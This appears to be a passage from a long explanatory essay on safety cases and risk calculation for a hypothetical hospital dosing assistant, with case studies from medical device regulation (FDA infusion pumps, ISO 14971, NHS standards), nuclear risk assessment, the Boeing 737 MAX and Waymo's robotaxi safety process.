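The figure is correct for the documents, but users may encounter a different accuracy. If 60 per cent of their questions concern the new documents, that accuracy is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.86. Another rule gives a pair of models the robustness of the weaker one, so 0.8 and 0.6 become 0.6. The true value could be as low as 0.4 if the pair succeeds only when both models do and they fail on different inputs, although Zhao describes the rule as conservative. Choosing the right rule matters more when the combination of results is automated, because people may not look at the calculation again.

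In the example, software also monitors the chatbot after release. When the rate of factual errors rises from 2 to 5 per cent, above the permitted 3 per cent, the software alerts the engineers. It also restores the previous version because the rate is above 4 per cent. The hospital could do the same with M if pharmacists audited drafts regularly. However, the records describe data, models and tools, and Zhao has no equivalent for a nurse who types the wrong weight. For judgements that are hard to measure, Zhao suggests a signed statement from an expert, which the hospital could use for its studies of clinicians.

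### The Nimrod and the search for supporting evidence

A safety case can have all the right parts and still be worthless if the people writing it have already decided that the system is safe. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod's safety case had taken nearly four years to write and cost over £400,000, according to passages from the official Nimrod Review (2009) in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

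Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who wrote it had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and writing the case became a box-ticking exercise. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his conclusion that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the accident. In a later speech, *Piper 25 Oil & Gas UK Conference*, published by Judiciary UK, he added that the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the work, which produced a large amount of paper.

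A long record without an accident is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. By the rule of 3/n, 30 years without a particular kind of accident rule out only rates above about one every ten years. A hospital that has used an assistant for two years without a known injury could easily overestimate the assistant's safety, especially if nobody has audited its drafts.

Leveson argued in 2011 that the safety case format encourages confirmation bias, because people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence in favour and explain away the rest. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, which is also how STPA works. Habli and colleagues cite her on the lack of robust evidence that safety cases work, and they accept that industries have adopted them mainly because they seem sensible.

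Supporters of safety cases reply that a safety case is a way of thinking about risk as well as a document, and that it turns into bureaucracy when an organisation adopts only the document. This is plausible, but it makes the method hard to test, because they can blame any failure on the wrong attitude. Haddon-Cave wanted to reform safety cases rather than abolish them. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* describes his proposal to replace them with "risk cases", which would be short and written by the organisation's own staff.

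Barrett and colleagues accept that developers will be biased and propose that other people argue against the safety case, as the prosecution argues against the defence in a trial. Colleagues who did not write the case would search it for defeaters, followed by reviewers from outside the company. In one example they cite, outside reviewers discovered that a missile defence system could launch by accident. A person involved attributed this partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

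The two biases cancel out only if both sides have similar resources. A reviewer with two weeks, no access to the raw data and a fee from the developer is unlikely to balance a team that has worked on the case for a year. The hospital could give its reviewer the drafts, the logs and the right to plant errors, and publish any defeaters the authors have not answered. It could also have the reviewer draw a fault tree before seeing the hospital's own, since a reviewer who starts from the authors' tree may overlook the same branches they did.

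## What do medical device regulators ask for?

The FDA asks makers of infusion pumps for a safety case that covers the device, its network and its users together. An infusion pump delivers drugs and other fluids into a patient at a controlled rate. Makers of other devices generally follow standards for risk management and software, which call for much of the same analysis. In England, the health service expects two safety cases for health software, one from the maker and one from the organisation that uses it.

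### FDA's safety case for infusion pumps

The request appears in FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), guidance that followed years of recalls and injury reports. From 2003, FDA saw a sharp increase in Class I recalls of infusion pumps, which are recalls of products with a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm. The most common problems included software error messages, use errors, broken parts, failed batteries and alarms, and pumps that delivered too much or too little fluid. Makers sometimes reported the cause as unknown, but later analyses traced many of these cases to design problems that the makers could have corrected during development.

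These pumps usually reach the US market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a new device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. A new pump usually differs from the old one in software, materials or design, and the maker has to show that the differences are safe. FDA recommends using a safety case to do this. The guidance isn't binding, and the argument may be qualitative, so a pump maker doesn't have to calculate a total probability as the hospital did.

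FDA draws the boundary of the system widely. It includes the pump, the tubing up to the patient, the accessories, any connected network, the place of use, the patient and the user. Users include the technicians who maintain the pump, so a technician who loads the wrong settings is part of the system too. The safety case has to address four hazards of this system:

| Hazard | What it covers |
|---|---|
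| Infusion delivery error | The right drug, but at the wrong time, dose or volume, or to the wrong patient or part of the body |
| Incorrect therapy | The wrong substance |
| Biological or chemical contamination | Unintended contact with a substance, or an unintended reaction to the intended one |
| Traumatic injury | Burns, cuts, electric shocks, air in a blood vessel |

FDA then gives examples of what could cause these hazards, from eight sources: operational, environmental, electrical, hardware, software, mechanical, biological and chemical, and use. Some of the software and use examples resemble events in the hospital's fault tree:

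| Source | Hazard | Possible cause | Event in the hospital's tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Incorrect software version | Somebody loads the wrong drug library | O: the checker is out of date |
| Software | Corrupted commands | A communication problem | I: the data feed drops part of the record |
| Use | Wrong settings | The user presses the wrong key or hits a key twice | U: the nurse types a wrong weight |
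| Use | The user ignores a warning | Warnings appear too often | R: the clinician misses the error |
| Use | The user bypasses the dose limits | The limits don't suit the current treatment | None |

The last row exposes a gap. The hospital's tree assumes that the checker stops every error it finds, but clinicians may be able to override it. Suppose they override 5 per cent of its correct warnings. A clinician who does so has already decided that the dose is right, so the later review won't stop it either. For errors from the model or the data feed, this adds

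0.0025 × 0.98 × 0.9 × 0.05 ≈ 0.00011

to the 0.000059 that the hospital calculated for that branch. The risk from the branch nearly triples, because one decision defeats two barriers.

The same wrong entry can have several causes. A nurse who means to enter 5 on a pump could get 55 because the key sticks, because the hardware registers one press as two, or because the nurse presses the key twice. An investigator who hears only that the nurse entered 55 could easily blame the nurse for a faulty key. In a fault tree, all three causes belong under one OR gate.

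The FDA presents its lists as examples and expects each maker to search for more. The search should cover common-cause failures, interactions between parts, predictable misuse, security breaches and maintenance. It should also cover the safeguards, since a safeguard can act too late, stop too soon or do something unsafe. In the hospital, a checker with outdated limits could block a correct and urgent dose. The delay would harm the child, but the hospital's top event covers only harmful doses, so this harm would need a separate fault tree.

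### Evidence from the complete system

The FDA wants makers to test the complete system in every available configuration. A maker may test representative configurations instead if it explains why the results apply to the others. For example, the length and diameter of the tubing can affect how accurately a pump delivers a drug, so a test with one set of tubing may not be valid for another. Makers also need a usability study. If simulated use isn't enough, they need a clinical investigation too.

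By this standard, the hospital's 1,500 dosing cases test only one component. To test the complete system, the hospital could plant 500 harmful drafts and send each one through the checker and then to a clinician. If the two barriers fail independently, about 12 drafts (0.118 × 0.2, or 2.4 per cent) should get through. If 25 got through, the hospital would know that the barriers tend to fail together, even if it couldn't yet explain why.

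Some of FDA's requests for software are hard to meet with a language model. For every known fault left in the software, FDA asks the maker where it is in the code, how to fix it, whether similar faults exist elsewhere and why it can't cause harm. If a model sometimes gives premature babies too much of a drug, the maker can't point to a line of code that contains the error.

FDA also asks makers of pumps that recommend doses to write out the dosing algorithm in symbols, define every parameter, justify the algorithm for the intended patients and show that the calculations are correct. A rule such as "10 mg per kilogram of body weight" is easy to present this way, but a language model has no equivalent formula that a pharmacist could check.

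The hospital's supplier could avoid this problem by dividing the work. The language model would find the relevant facts in the record, such as a test result that shows weak kidneys, and an ordinary program would calculate the dose from them. The supplier could then write out and verify the calculation, and the model evaluation would only have to measure how often the model finds the right facts. An error in those facts would still produce a wrong dose, but a clinician can check a short list of facts more easily than a calculated dose.

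### The confidence case and reports from use

An argument that every listed hazard is under control does not cover hazards missing from the list. FDA therefore recommends a separate argument, often called a confidence case, that the hazard analysis is accurate and complete. It includes the techniques and procedures the maker used and their results. The hospital's claim that its list of hazards is complete would belong in the confidence case.

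Such an argument can't prove that a list is complete, but it lets a reviewer ask specific questions, such as whether anyone who works night shifts took part in the analysis. A reviewer could have challenged AECL's fault tree for the Therac-25 in this way, because it excluded software errors.

FDA reviewers also compare the safety case with reports from pumps already in use. Suppose a maker argues that its keypad prevents double entries, but an older pump with the same keypad has 40 complaints about double entries. The complaints are a defeater (a reason to doubt the argument), and the maker has to change the keypad or explain why the new pump is different.

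US law requires device makers to report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, even when nobody was hurt. According to the FDA, a fail-safe feature doesn't release the maker from this duty. Reports of near misses are useful for a fault tree because they show how often the barriers are needed. A pump that stops itself in time 50 times a year has a frequent fault and a good barrier, but an injury count of zero would show neither. However, reports are better for contradicting a safety case than for confirming it, because staff may not notice or report a fault.

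### Did the safety cases make pumps safer?

FDA tried out safety cases with 30 submissions between April 2010 and August 2012. According to FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, makers took longer to answer the agency's questions, but they withdrew fewer applications, and more pumps received clearance. FDA's review time did not change significantly.

These results about the approval process suggest that makers could produce safety cases without slowing the regulator down, though with some burden on themselves. More clearances could mean that the pumps were better, or only that the applications were easier to follow. The guidance's stated aim was to reduce recalls and injuries, but FDA's account gives no figures for either.

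Recall figures alone would be hard to interpret. FDA began inspecting all 20 registered pump makers in November 2011, and it reports that the findings improved over time. The inspections could explain a later fall in recalls, or a rise if inspectors found more old faults. To separate the effect of safety cases from that of inspections, researchers would need to compare similar pumps with and without safety cases, and count injuries per hour of use instead of recalls.

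### ISO 14971 and the probability of harm

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. According to the summary in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026), it requires makers to identify hazards and hazardous situations, estimate and evaluate the risks, choose and verify safeguards, assess the residual risk, and keep drawing on information from production and use. The standard lists fault trees as one possible method, but makers can use others.

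Hazard, hazardous situation and harm have the same meanings in the standard as in the kitchen example at the start. An annex to the standard divides the probability of harm into two parts:

P(harm) = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. *Improving safety claims in digital health interventions* (Harrison, Maple and colleagues, 2024) points out that the probability of harm also depends on whether anyone can avoid or limit it. A nurse who notices an overdose at the bedside, or a doctor who has an antidote, would lower P2.

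The hospital's fault tree estimates P1, because its top event is a harmful dose reaching a child. In the design with the age comparison, where clinicians decide on a dose first, P1 is 0.000099. If one in five such doses injured the child (another invented figure), the probability of injury would be about 0.00002 per draft, or one in 50,000.

P2 can change which errors matter most. Suppose a harmful dose of a mild painkiller reaches a child once in 1,000 doses and causes an injury in 1 per cent of those cases, so the probability of injury is 0.00001 per dose. A harmful dose of a heart drug might reach a child only once in 10,000 doses but cause an injury half the time, so the probability is 0.00005 per dose. The heart drug is five times as likely to injure a child, although the error is a tenth as common. A hospital relying on a model evaluation that counts both errors equally would focus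 on the painkiller.

After dealing with each risk, the maker has to weigh the overall residual risk against the benefits of using the device. The standard doesn't set an acceptable level, so the maker has to define its own criteria in advance. This step can reveal problems that are missed when each risk is analyzed separately. For example, the hospital's supplier might add one warning for old weights, another for allergies and a third for kidney disease. Each would reduce its own risk if it were the only one, but a clinician who sees three warnings on most drafts may stop reading any of them.

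### IEC 62304 and the assumption that software fails

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, requires makers to assume that their software fails when they classify it by the harm it could contribute to. This rule seems to leave no role for model evaluations. The original 2006 edition set the probability of failure at 100 per cent, and the 2015 amendment kept the assumption that the software fails.

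The class depends on the harm that could follow after counting safeguards outside the software:

| Class | Worst outcome if the software fails |
|---|---|
| A | No unacceptable risk |
| B | An injury that is not serious |
| C | Death or serious injury |

A higher class requires more detailed design documents and more verification. The rule exists because engineers have not agreed on how to estimate the probability that software will fail. A valve wears out at a rate its maker can measure, but a programming error is present from the start, and its failure rate depends on how often the input that triggers it occurs.

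Applied to the hospital, the rule means setting M, the probability that the model writes a harmful dose, to 1. Every draft is then harmful, and only the checker and the clinician can stop it:

0.118 × 0.2 ≈ 0.024

That is about 2.4 harmful doses per 100 drafts, more than 200 times the hospital's limit of 1 in 10,000. If clinicians still missed 20 per cent of harmful drafts, the checker could fail on no more than one in 2,000 of them to meet the limit. The 2.4 per cent figure also assumes that the checker is separate enough from the assistant. The standard lets makers count an independent program as an outside safeguard, but this checker relies on the same typed weight as the assistant. A reviewer who did not accept it as an outside safeguard would set its probability of failure to 1 as well, leaving 20 harmful doses per 100 drafts.

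These figures measure how much protection remains when the model fails. They are not forecasts, because no hospital would keep a model that got every dose wrong. The evaluation score doesn't affect them, and the software would be in the same class after 150,000 clean test cases as after 1,500. This prevents a maker from using a tiny failure probability to justify weak barriers, as AECL did with the Therac-25.

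The assumption is also more realistic for a language model than it sounds. Any single draft is unlikely to be harmful, but at the expected rate of about 20 harmful drafts a year, the chance of a year without any is about one in 500 million. The hospital therefore needs barriers whatever the score.

But with M set to 1, the calculation gives the same result for a good model and a bad one. If a new version wrote 2 harmful doses in 10,000 drafts instead of 20, children would be safer, yet the result would still be 2.4 per 100. A hospital that relied on this calculation alone would have no reason to choose the better model.

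The two standards allow both calculations. IEC 62304 sets the assumption for classifying the software, while under ISO 14971 makers estimate the risk, or list the possible consequences when they can't estimate a probability. The hospital could therefore report separately that the model writes at most 2 harmful doses per 1,000 drafts and that the barriers let through 2.4 per cent of those. A reviewer who distrusts the evaluation can use a higher figure for the model and see how much the total changes.

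### Guidance for devices that use AI

BS/AAMI 34971, a 2023 guide from British and American standards bodies, explains how to apply ISO 14971 to machine learning. It keeps the standard's process and adds problems to look for, such as biased or unrepresentative data, users who trust the output too much, and systems that continue to learn after release.

FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software covers the whole life of a product. FDA recommends that makers describe the model and its data, report how well the device works for different groups of patients, consider whether users can understand the information it provides, and explain how they will monitor its performance after release. This includes much of the evidence that would go into the hospital's safety case, but unlike the infusion pump guidance, the draft does not call for one connected argument.

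Updates are a particular problem because makers may want to change an AI model often, and a significant change to a device normally needs a new application. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker obtain approval for certain changes in advance. FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts, which could look like this for the hospital's assistant:

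| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Description of the changes | New versions of the model, for the same drugs and wards |
| Protocol for making and testing them | At least 1,500 new dosing cases, with a separate limit for newborns; if a version fails, the old one stays in use |
| Assessment of their impact | How errors in the new version could affect the checker and the clinicians |

A plan like this works best when the maker controls the model. A supplier that rents a general-purpose model from a developer may not know what will change in the next version or when the current one will be withdrawn. It can still decide in advance which tests any replacement must pass, and those tests should cover the barriers as well as the model.

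Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that examining the software alone cannot establish that a health care AI system is safe. Their example, AI Clinician, uses 48 items from the patient's record to recommend doses of fluids and blood pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. Some fluid losses never appear in the record, so the software might recommend more fluid for a patient who visibly has too much. A clinician at the bedside could prevent that harm, so the clinician is part of the system.

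Habli, Lawton and Porter argue that the software adds little value if clinicians work out their own answer every time, but that clinicians are no longer a safeguard if they accept its advice blindly. One compromise is to have clinicians decide independently only for the most dangerous drugs. How well this works depends on the hospital's staff and workload, and the maker can't test that in advance for every customer.

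### Two safety cases in England

England's National Health Service (NHS) divides the work between makers of health software, who follow the standard DCB0129, and the organisations that deploy it, which follow DCB0160. Both standards require a process for managing clinical risk. They date from 2009 and their current versions from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. As Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues explain in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, a maker can reuse one safety case for all its customers, but each deploying organisation needs a separate safety case for every product. A clinical safety officer, who is a clinician trained in digital safety, has to carry out the assessments.

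For the dosing assistant, most claims would need evidence from both sides:

| Claim | Evidence from the maker | Evidence from the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Model errors are rare | The dosing cases | A comparison of those cases with the hospital's own patients |
| Typed weights are correct | Tests of the screen with nurses | Second weighings on the wards |
| The checker stops errors | Tests with planted errors | Logs showing that staff keep it on and up to date |
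| Clinicians catch harmful drafts | Tests of how clearly the screen shows the facts | A review study with the hospital's own clinicians |

*A framework for synthesis of safety justification for digitally enabled healthcare services* (Despotou, Ryan and colleagues, 2017) works through a similar division for an emergency department. Three safeguards protect patients from a wrong prescription: guidance for the prescriber, an electronic alert and a review by another clinician. All three have to fail before the error becomes a hazard. Either the maker or the hospital can be responsible for a safeguard, and the safety case should record which. In the paper's analysis, the review also protects against a second failure, so a shift too busy for proper reviews would weaken the defence against both.

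The division creates a new source of error because each side makes assumptions about the other. Suppose the maker's safety case assumes that clinicians miss 20 per cent of harmful drafts, which gives the age-comparison design a total of 0.000099. If a hospital finds that its own clinicians miss 30 per cent, the total rises to about 0.00015, which is above the limit, although the maker's case contains no mistake. The hospital will discover this only if the maker has stated the 20 per cent as a condition and somebody at the hospital compares the two figures.

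### The Welsh ambulance study

Emergency call operators fail to recognise about a quarter of cardiac arrests that happen outside hospital. The Danish company Corti makes an AI system that listens to calls and alerts the operator to a possible cardiac arrest. In *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues (2022) planned a safety case for the Welsh Ambulance Service's use of the system, drawing on the two NHS standards. Two members of the team work for Corti.

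In a Danish study of past calls, the AI recognised cardiac arrests better and faster than the operators. In a later Danish trial with live calls, it again did better than the operators, but operators who received its alerts did not improve significantly. Sujan and colleagues suggest that the system may have raised so many false alarms that operators lost confidence in it, or that the operators may already have been too good to improve much.

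The first explanation is plausible because cardiac arrests are a tiny share of calls. The UK has about 60,000 a year outside hospital, so Wales, with about 3 million people, might have 2,700. Its ambulance service handles more than half a million calls a year. If the system recognised 85 per cent of the arrests and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the other calls (both rates are invented), it would raise about 2,300 correct alerts and 10,000 false ones. About four in five alerts would be wrong, and an operator could reasonably start to doubt them.

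Language is another problem. The developers had trained the system on American and Australian English, Danish and Swedish, and were testing it on British English. Some callers in Wales speak Welsh, and there are few recordings of cardiac arrest calls in Welsh to train or test it with. If the developers found 30 and the system recognised all of them, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its miss rate would still be almost 10 per cent. Sujan and colleagues want the safety case to include an argument and evidence that the system can handle calls in Welsh.

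Their plan begins with the hazards of the whole ambulance service. The team would turn these into requirements for the AI and its screen, then test the system in simulation, measuring operators' workload and how long they take to recognise a cardiac arrest and act. They would also interview 15 to 20 staff, including operators, paramedics and IT workers. Starting with hazards is sensible, because a team that began with the model's accuracy might never ask about Welsh or about operators who ignore alerts. The team can't learn from simulation how operators will treat alerts after months of false alarms, so the service would still need data from live use.

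### How many NHS organisations comply?

In early 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England. 178 organisations reported how many digital products they used, for a total of 14,747 deployments, counting each product once for every organisation that uses it.

| Safety cases for the product | Share of deployments |
|---|---|
| From both maker and organisation | 17.3% |
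| From only one of them | 13.3% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

Oskrochi and colleagues conclude that more than 10,000 deployments have no documented assurance. That figure matches 70 per cent of all 14,747 deployments, but the organisations that gave usable data on full compliance had only 9,292 between them. The true number could be lower or higher, depending on the organisations that didn't answer. Some of these products may also be safe, because an organisation can have safeguards it hasn't documented, but without the documents it can't show which dangers it considered.

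Lack of staff is one likely reason. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* (2026) reports a follow-up analysis in which NHS trusts averaged the equivalent of 1.3 full-time safety officers. With about 107 products per trust, each full-time officer would be responsible for about 82. In a working year of 220 days, that leaves less than three days per product, and many officers have other duties too. The researchers also found that organisations often misunderstood the standards and had no central list of their software.

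These problems make it harder for a maker to rely on its customers. The maker's safety case might assume that every hospital measures how often its clinicians miss errors, but a typical trust has both safety cases for only about a quarter of its products. The researchers propose that a central body assess products, hospitals manage local risks, and the health care regulator enforce the standards. Central assessment would save hundreds of organisations from repeating the same work, but it could not replace local measurements such as the second weighings.

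NHS England is revising both standards. It held 11 focus groups in 2025. All of them identified gaps, including the governance of AI, and wanted the standards to remain mandatory. A public consultation followed, from 29 June to 11 September 2026 (NHS England, *Review of digital clinical safety standards*).

The revised standards will probably have more legal force. NHS England says health organisations only have to "have regard to" the current versions. Parliament has since changed the underlying duty to "must comply", effective July 2025, and since February 2026 that duty can be extended to IT suppliers. NHS England expects future revisions to use these powers.

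## How are machine and human failures combined for cars, aircraft and nuclear plants?

Nuclear analysts give each human error a probability and enter it in the same calculation as pump and valve failures. Aircraft makers mostly assume that the crew will respond correctly, and they use that assumption to help decide how reliable the equipment has to be. Makers of driverless cars can't rely on a driver, so they test the cars against the mistakes of other people on the road.

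### Nuclear plants: a probability for every error

For decades, US engineers designed reactors by fixed rules and made little use of probabilities, according to the foreword of an NRC guide. This changed with probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely each accident is and how bad its consequences would be. Its first full-scope use was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975.

The method joins two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from something that goes wrong and works forward, branching wherever a safeguard can succeed or fail. Suppose a small pipe breaks and cooling water leaks out of the reactor. Pumps have to inject fresh water from a tank. Before the tank runs dry, the operators have to switch the pumps to the water that has collected at the bottom of the building. In this simplified example with invented numbers, such a break happens once in 1,000 years of operation:

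| Injection | Switch to collected water | Result | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The core stays cool | 0.000995 |
| Works | Fails (0.004) | Core damage | 0.000004 |
| Fails (0.001) | Makes no difference | Core damage | 0.000001 |

Each failure probability in the event tree comes from a fault tree. For the switch, the fault tree has an OR gate with two basic events: the operators don't act in time (0.003), or a valve doesn't open (0.001). The accident sequence in the middle row therefore has the frequency

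0.001 × 0.999 × 0.004 ≈ 0.000004

The total frequency of core damage is 0.000005 a year, and the operators' error accounts for 60 per cent of it. The pumps and the valve may share a power supply, so software merges the fault trees along each sequence before it calculates anything.

If better training made the operators' error ten times rarer, the total would fall by only 54 per cent, because the equipment failures would remain. If the error became ten times as common, the total would rise more than sixfold. Early sensitivity analyses of reactor risk likewise found that higher human error rates raised the probability of a core melt considerably, but lower ones helped only a little unless the equipment improved too. Samanta, Wong and colleagues (1989), in *Risk Sensitivity to Human Error*, ran such an analysis for the Oconee plant in South Carolina.

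The 1975 study estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. It also found that small leaks and human errors mattered more than the sudden break of a very large pipe, which regulators had focused on. In 1978, a review group criticised the study for greatly understating its uncertainty, but considered the finding about small leaks and human errors important. In March 1979, a relief valve at Three Mile Island stuck open, and operators who misunderstood their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. The NRC later asked every US plant to look for its own weak points and received 75 studies covering 108 reactors.

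The share of the risk that comes from people is hard to estimate. *Review of Findings for Human Error Contribution to Risk in Operating Events* covers 48 incidents at US plants, and human performance played a role in 37 of them. The researchers had searched for cases in which human performance was a major contributor, so the 77 per cent share doesn't apply to incidents in general. A more useful finding is that latent errors, which people make before an incident without anyone noticing, were about four times as common as errors during the response. A valve that a maintenance crew leaves closed is a typical latent error. In the hospital, the closest equivalent is a checker that staff have forgotten to switch back on.

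For incidents like these, the NRC calculates the probability that core damage would have followed, given what had already failed. This lets analysts rank near misses without waiting for an accident.

A large plant model has so many cut sets that the software discards those below a certain probability. If two operator errors each have a probability of 0.001, the software multiplies these to get one in a million and may discard the pair before analysts check whether the first error makes the second more likely. In *Human Reliability Dependency Analysis and Model Integration Process*, Grobbelaar, Hirt and colleagues therefore set human error probabilities artificially high for the first run, so that the software keeps these pairs, and correct them afterwards. This becomes difficult in models with more than 100 human errors, because the number of combinations grows exponentially.

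### Aircraft: the crew as an assumption

ARP4761A, a guide from the engineering association SAE International, describes how aircraft makers can show that their systems meet the certification rules. The current version dates from December 2023. Engineers list the ways each function could fail and classify every failure by its effect. The class then sets the target:

| Class of failure | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
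|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 |

The maker then builds fault trees and looks for shared causes of failure, such as a burst engine that cuts several lines at once or a bad batch of identical parts. It must also show that no single fault can cause a catastrophic or hazardous failure.

A failure's severity class depends partly on how the crew responds. A failure may count as major if pilots can easily handle it but catastrophic if they can't, which makes the target 10,000 times as strict. An assumption about the crew therefore determines how much redundancy and analysis the equipment gets, before anyone draws a fault tree.

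Boeing made such an assumption about the 737 MAX. The aircraft's MCAS function pushed the nose down when a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed, killing 157. On both flights, MCAS pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a falsely high reading. When the pilots corrected this with their trim switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. This happened more than 20 times in six minutes on the Lion Air flight.

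The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS. Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake, and had classified this hazard as "major". It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem and immediately counteract it with the normal controls, without needing exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that if the stabiliser (the movable surface at the tail) kept moving, pilots would follow the runaway stabiliser procedure, which includes switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. Boeing made these assumptions for all its models, and Federal Aviation Administration guidance allowed them.

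Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly, without simulating a faulty sensor. On the real flights, the sensor's false reading also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots therefore had to interpret several symptoms that pointed to different procedures, rather than the single symptom tested in the simulator.

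Three crews are known to have faced the fault. On the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before its crash, the captain switched the motor off, on and off again, and the crew landed safely. The Ethiopian crew apparently switched it off as well, but the nose was already trimmed so far down that they had to keep pulling on the controls. Shortly before the crash, the motor was apparently on again, and MCAS activated again. According to the NTSB, each crew responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

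A rough calculation shows how reliable crews had to be for the assumption to hold. Suppose the sensor fails in this way once in 100,000 flight hours, the most that the class "major" allows. Crews could then mishandle the failure at most once in 10,000 times if crashes from this cause were to stay below one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of 3/n, demonstrating that would take about 30,000 crews handling the failure in a simulator without one mistake. If crews mishandled it once in 100 times, a common starting value for errors of diagnosis in nuclear analysis, crashes would be 100 times as frequent as the limit allows. Even a crude nuclear-style estimate would have exposed the problem.

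The FAA had known of the gap since at least 2002, when a joint study with industry found no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular aircraft design and called for better ways to include people in safety assessments. In 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations, including that manufacturers consider every alert a failure could set off, that the FAA develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and that aircraft show more clearly which action to take first.

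The FAA first responded to the Lion Air crash by expanding the instructions in the flight manual, which again relied on the pilots. After the second crash, Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors, act only once per event and leave the pilots enough control to overcome it, and the 737 MAX returned to service in the United States in late 2020. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which directed the FAA to revisit its assumptions about pilots' responses. The FAA's 2024 revision of its system safety rule dealt mainly with hidden equipment failures.

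### Cars: three standards for different problems

| Standard | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults, when electronics don't work as designed | The cable to a brake controller breaks |
| ISO 21448 | Harm without a fault, from insufficient performance or foreseeable misuse | The camera works, but the software doesn't recognise a man carrying a mattress |
| UL 4600 | A safety case for the whole autonomous product | One argument that covers the driving software, maintenance and charging |

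ISO 26262 relies on drivers much as the aircraft rules rely on pilots. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises, and whether the people involved can still avoid the harm (controllability). A hazard that nearly every driver could control needs less protection. This reduction mostly disappears when the car has no driver.

According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), ISO 26262 also does not explicitly require carmakers to calculate a vehicle's total risk. In practice, they reduce the risk of one hazard at a time, so many risks that each look acceptable could still add up to an unacceptable total.

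### How Waymo decides that a car is ready

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, described its safety case in 2023. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, set "absence of unreasonable risk" as the top claim and divide the hazards into three categories:

- Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle, such as a blind spot caused by where the sensors sit.
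- Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, for example too close to a cyclist.
- In-service operational hazards come from everything around the driving, such as unsecured cargo or a stranger who gets into the car.

The categories overlap, and one hazard can need measures from several. The case covers the whole service, including dispatchers, roadside crews and the remote staff who send advice to a car when the right action is unclear.

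*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria that Waymo uses to approve a new release. Some concern process, such as whether engineers have finished the hazard analysis, and others concern performance. For one performance criterion, Waymo simulates conflicts that other road users start, such as a driver running a red light, and compares the car with a model of an alert, sober human driver. For another, it uses real and simulated collisions to predict a crash rate per million miles. The criteria also cover cyberattacks, traffic rules, and cars that stop where they shouldn't.

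The owner of each method reports the results, a committee of senior managers drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board also decides how to release the software, and can exclude driving in dense fog, start with part of the fleet, or limit the miles driven in each city. If the evidence can't rule out a rate as high as one serious crash per million miles, a limit of 100,000 miles would keep the expected number of serious crashes at or below 0.1 while Waymo collects more data.

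At Waymo, the board weighs the twelve results by judgement instead of adding them together because, according to Favarò and colleagues, a complete numerical total of risks from such different sources is not currently achievable. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although a single event has blocked a release in the past. Relying on judgement avoids false precision, but it makes the decision hard for an outsider to check, especially since the paper leaves out the targets. The team that writes the safety case is separate from the teams that run the tests, and another reviewer looks for bias, but all of them work for Waymo.

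### Waymo's record on the road

Waymo has published crash data for more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. It reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. That amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes and, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 55 fewer serious ones.

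These figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,026, which is a large enough sample to be convincing. They had only about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 85 to 99 per cent. Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report on fatal crashes separately.

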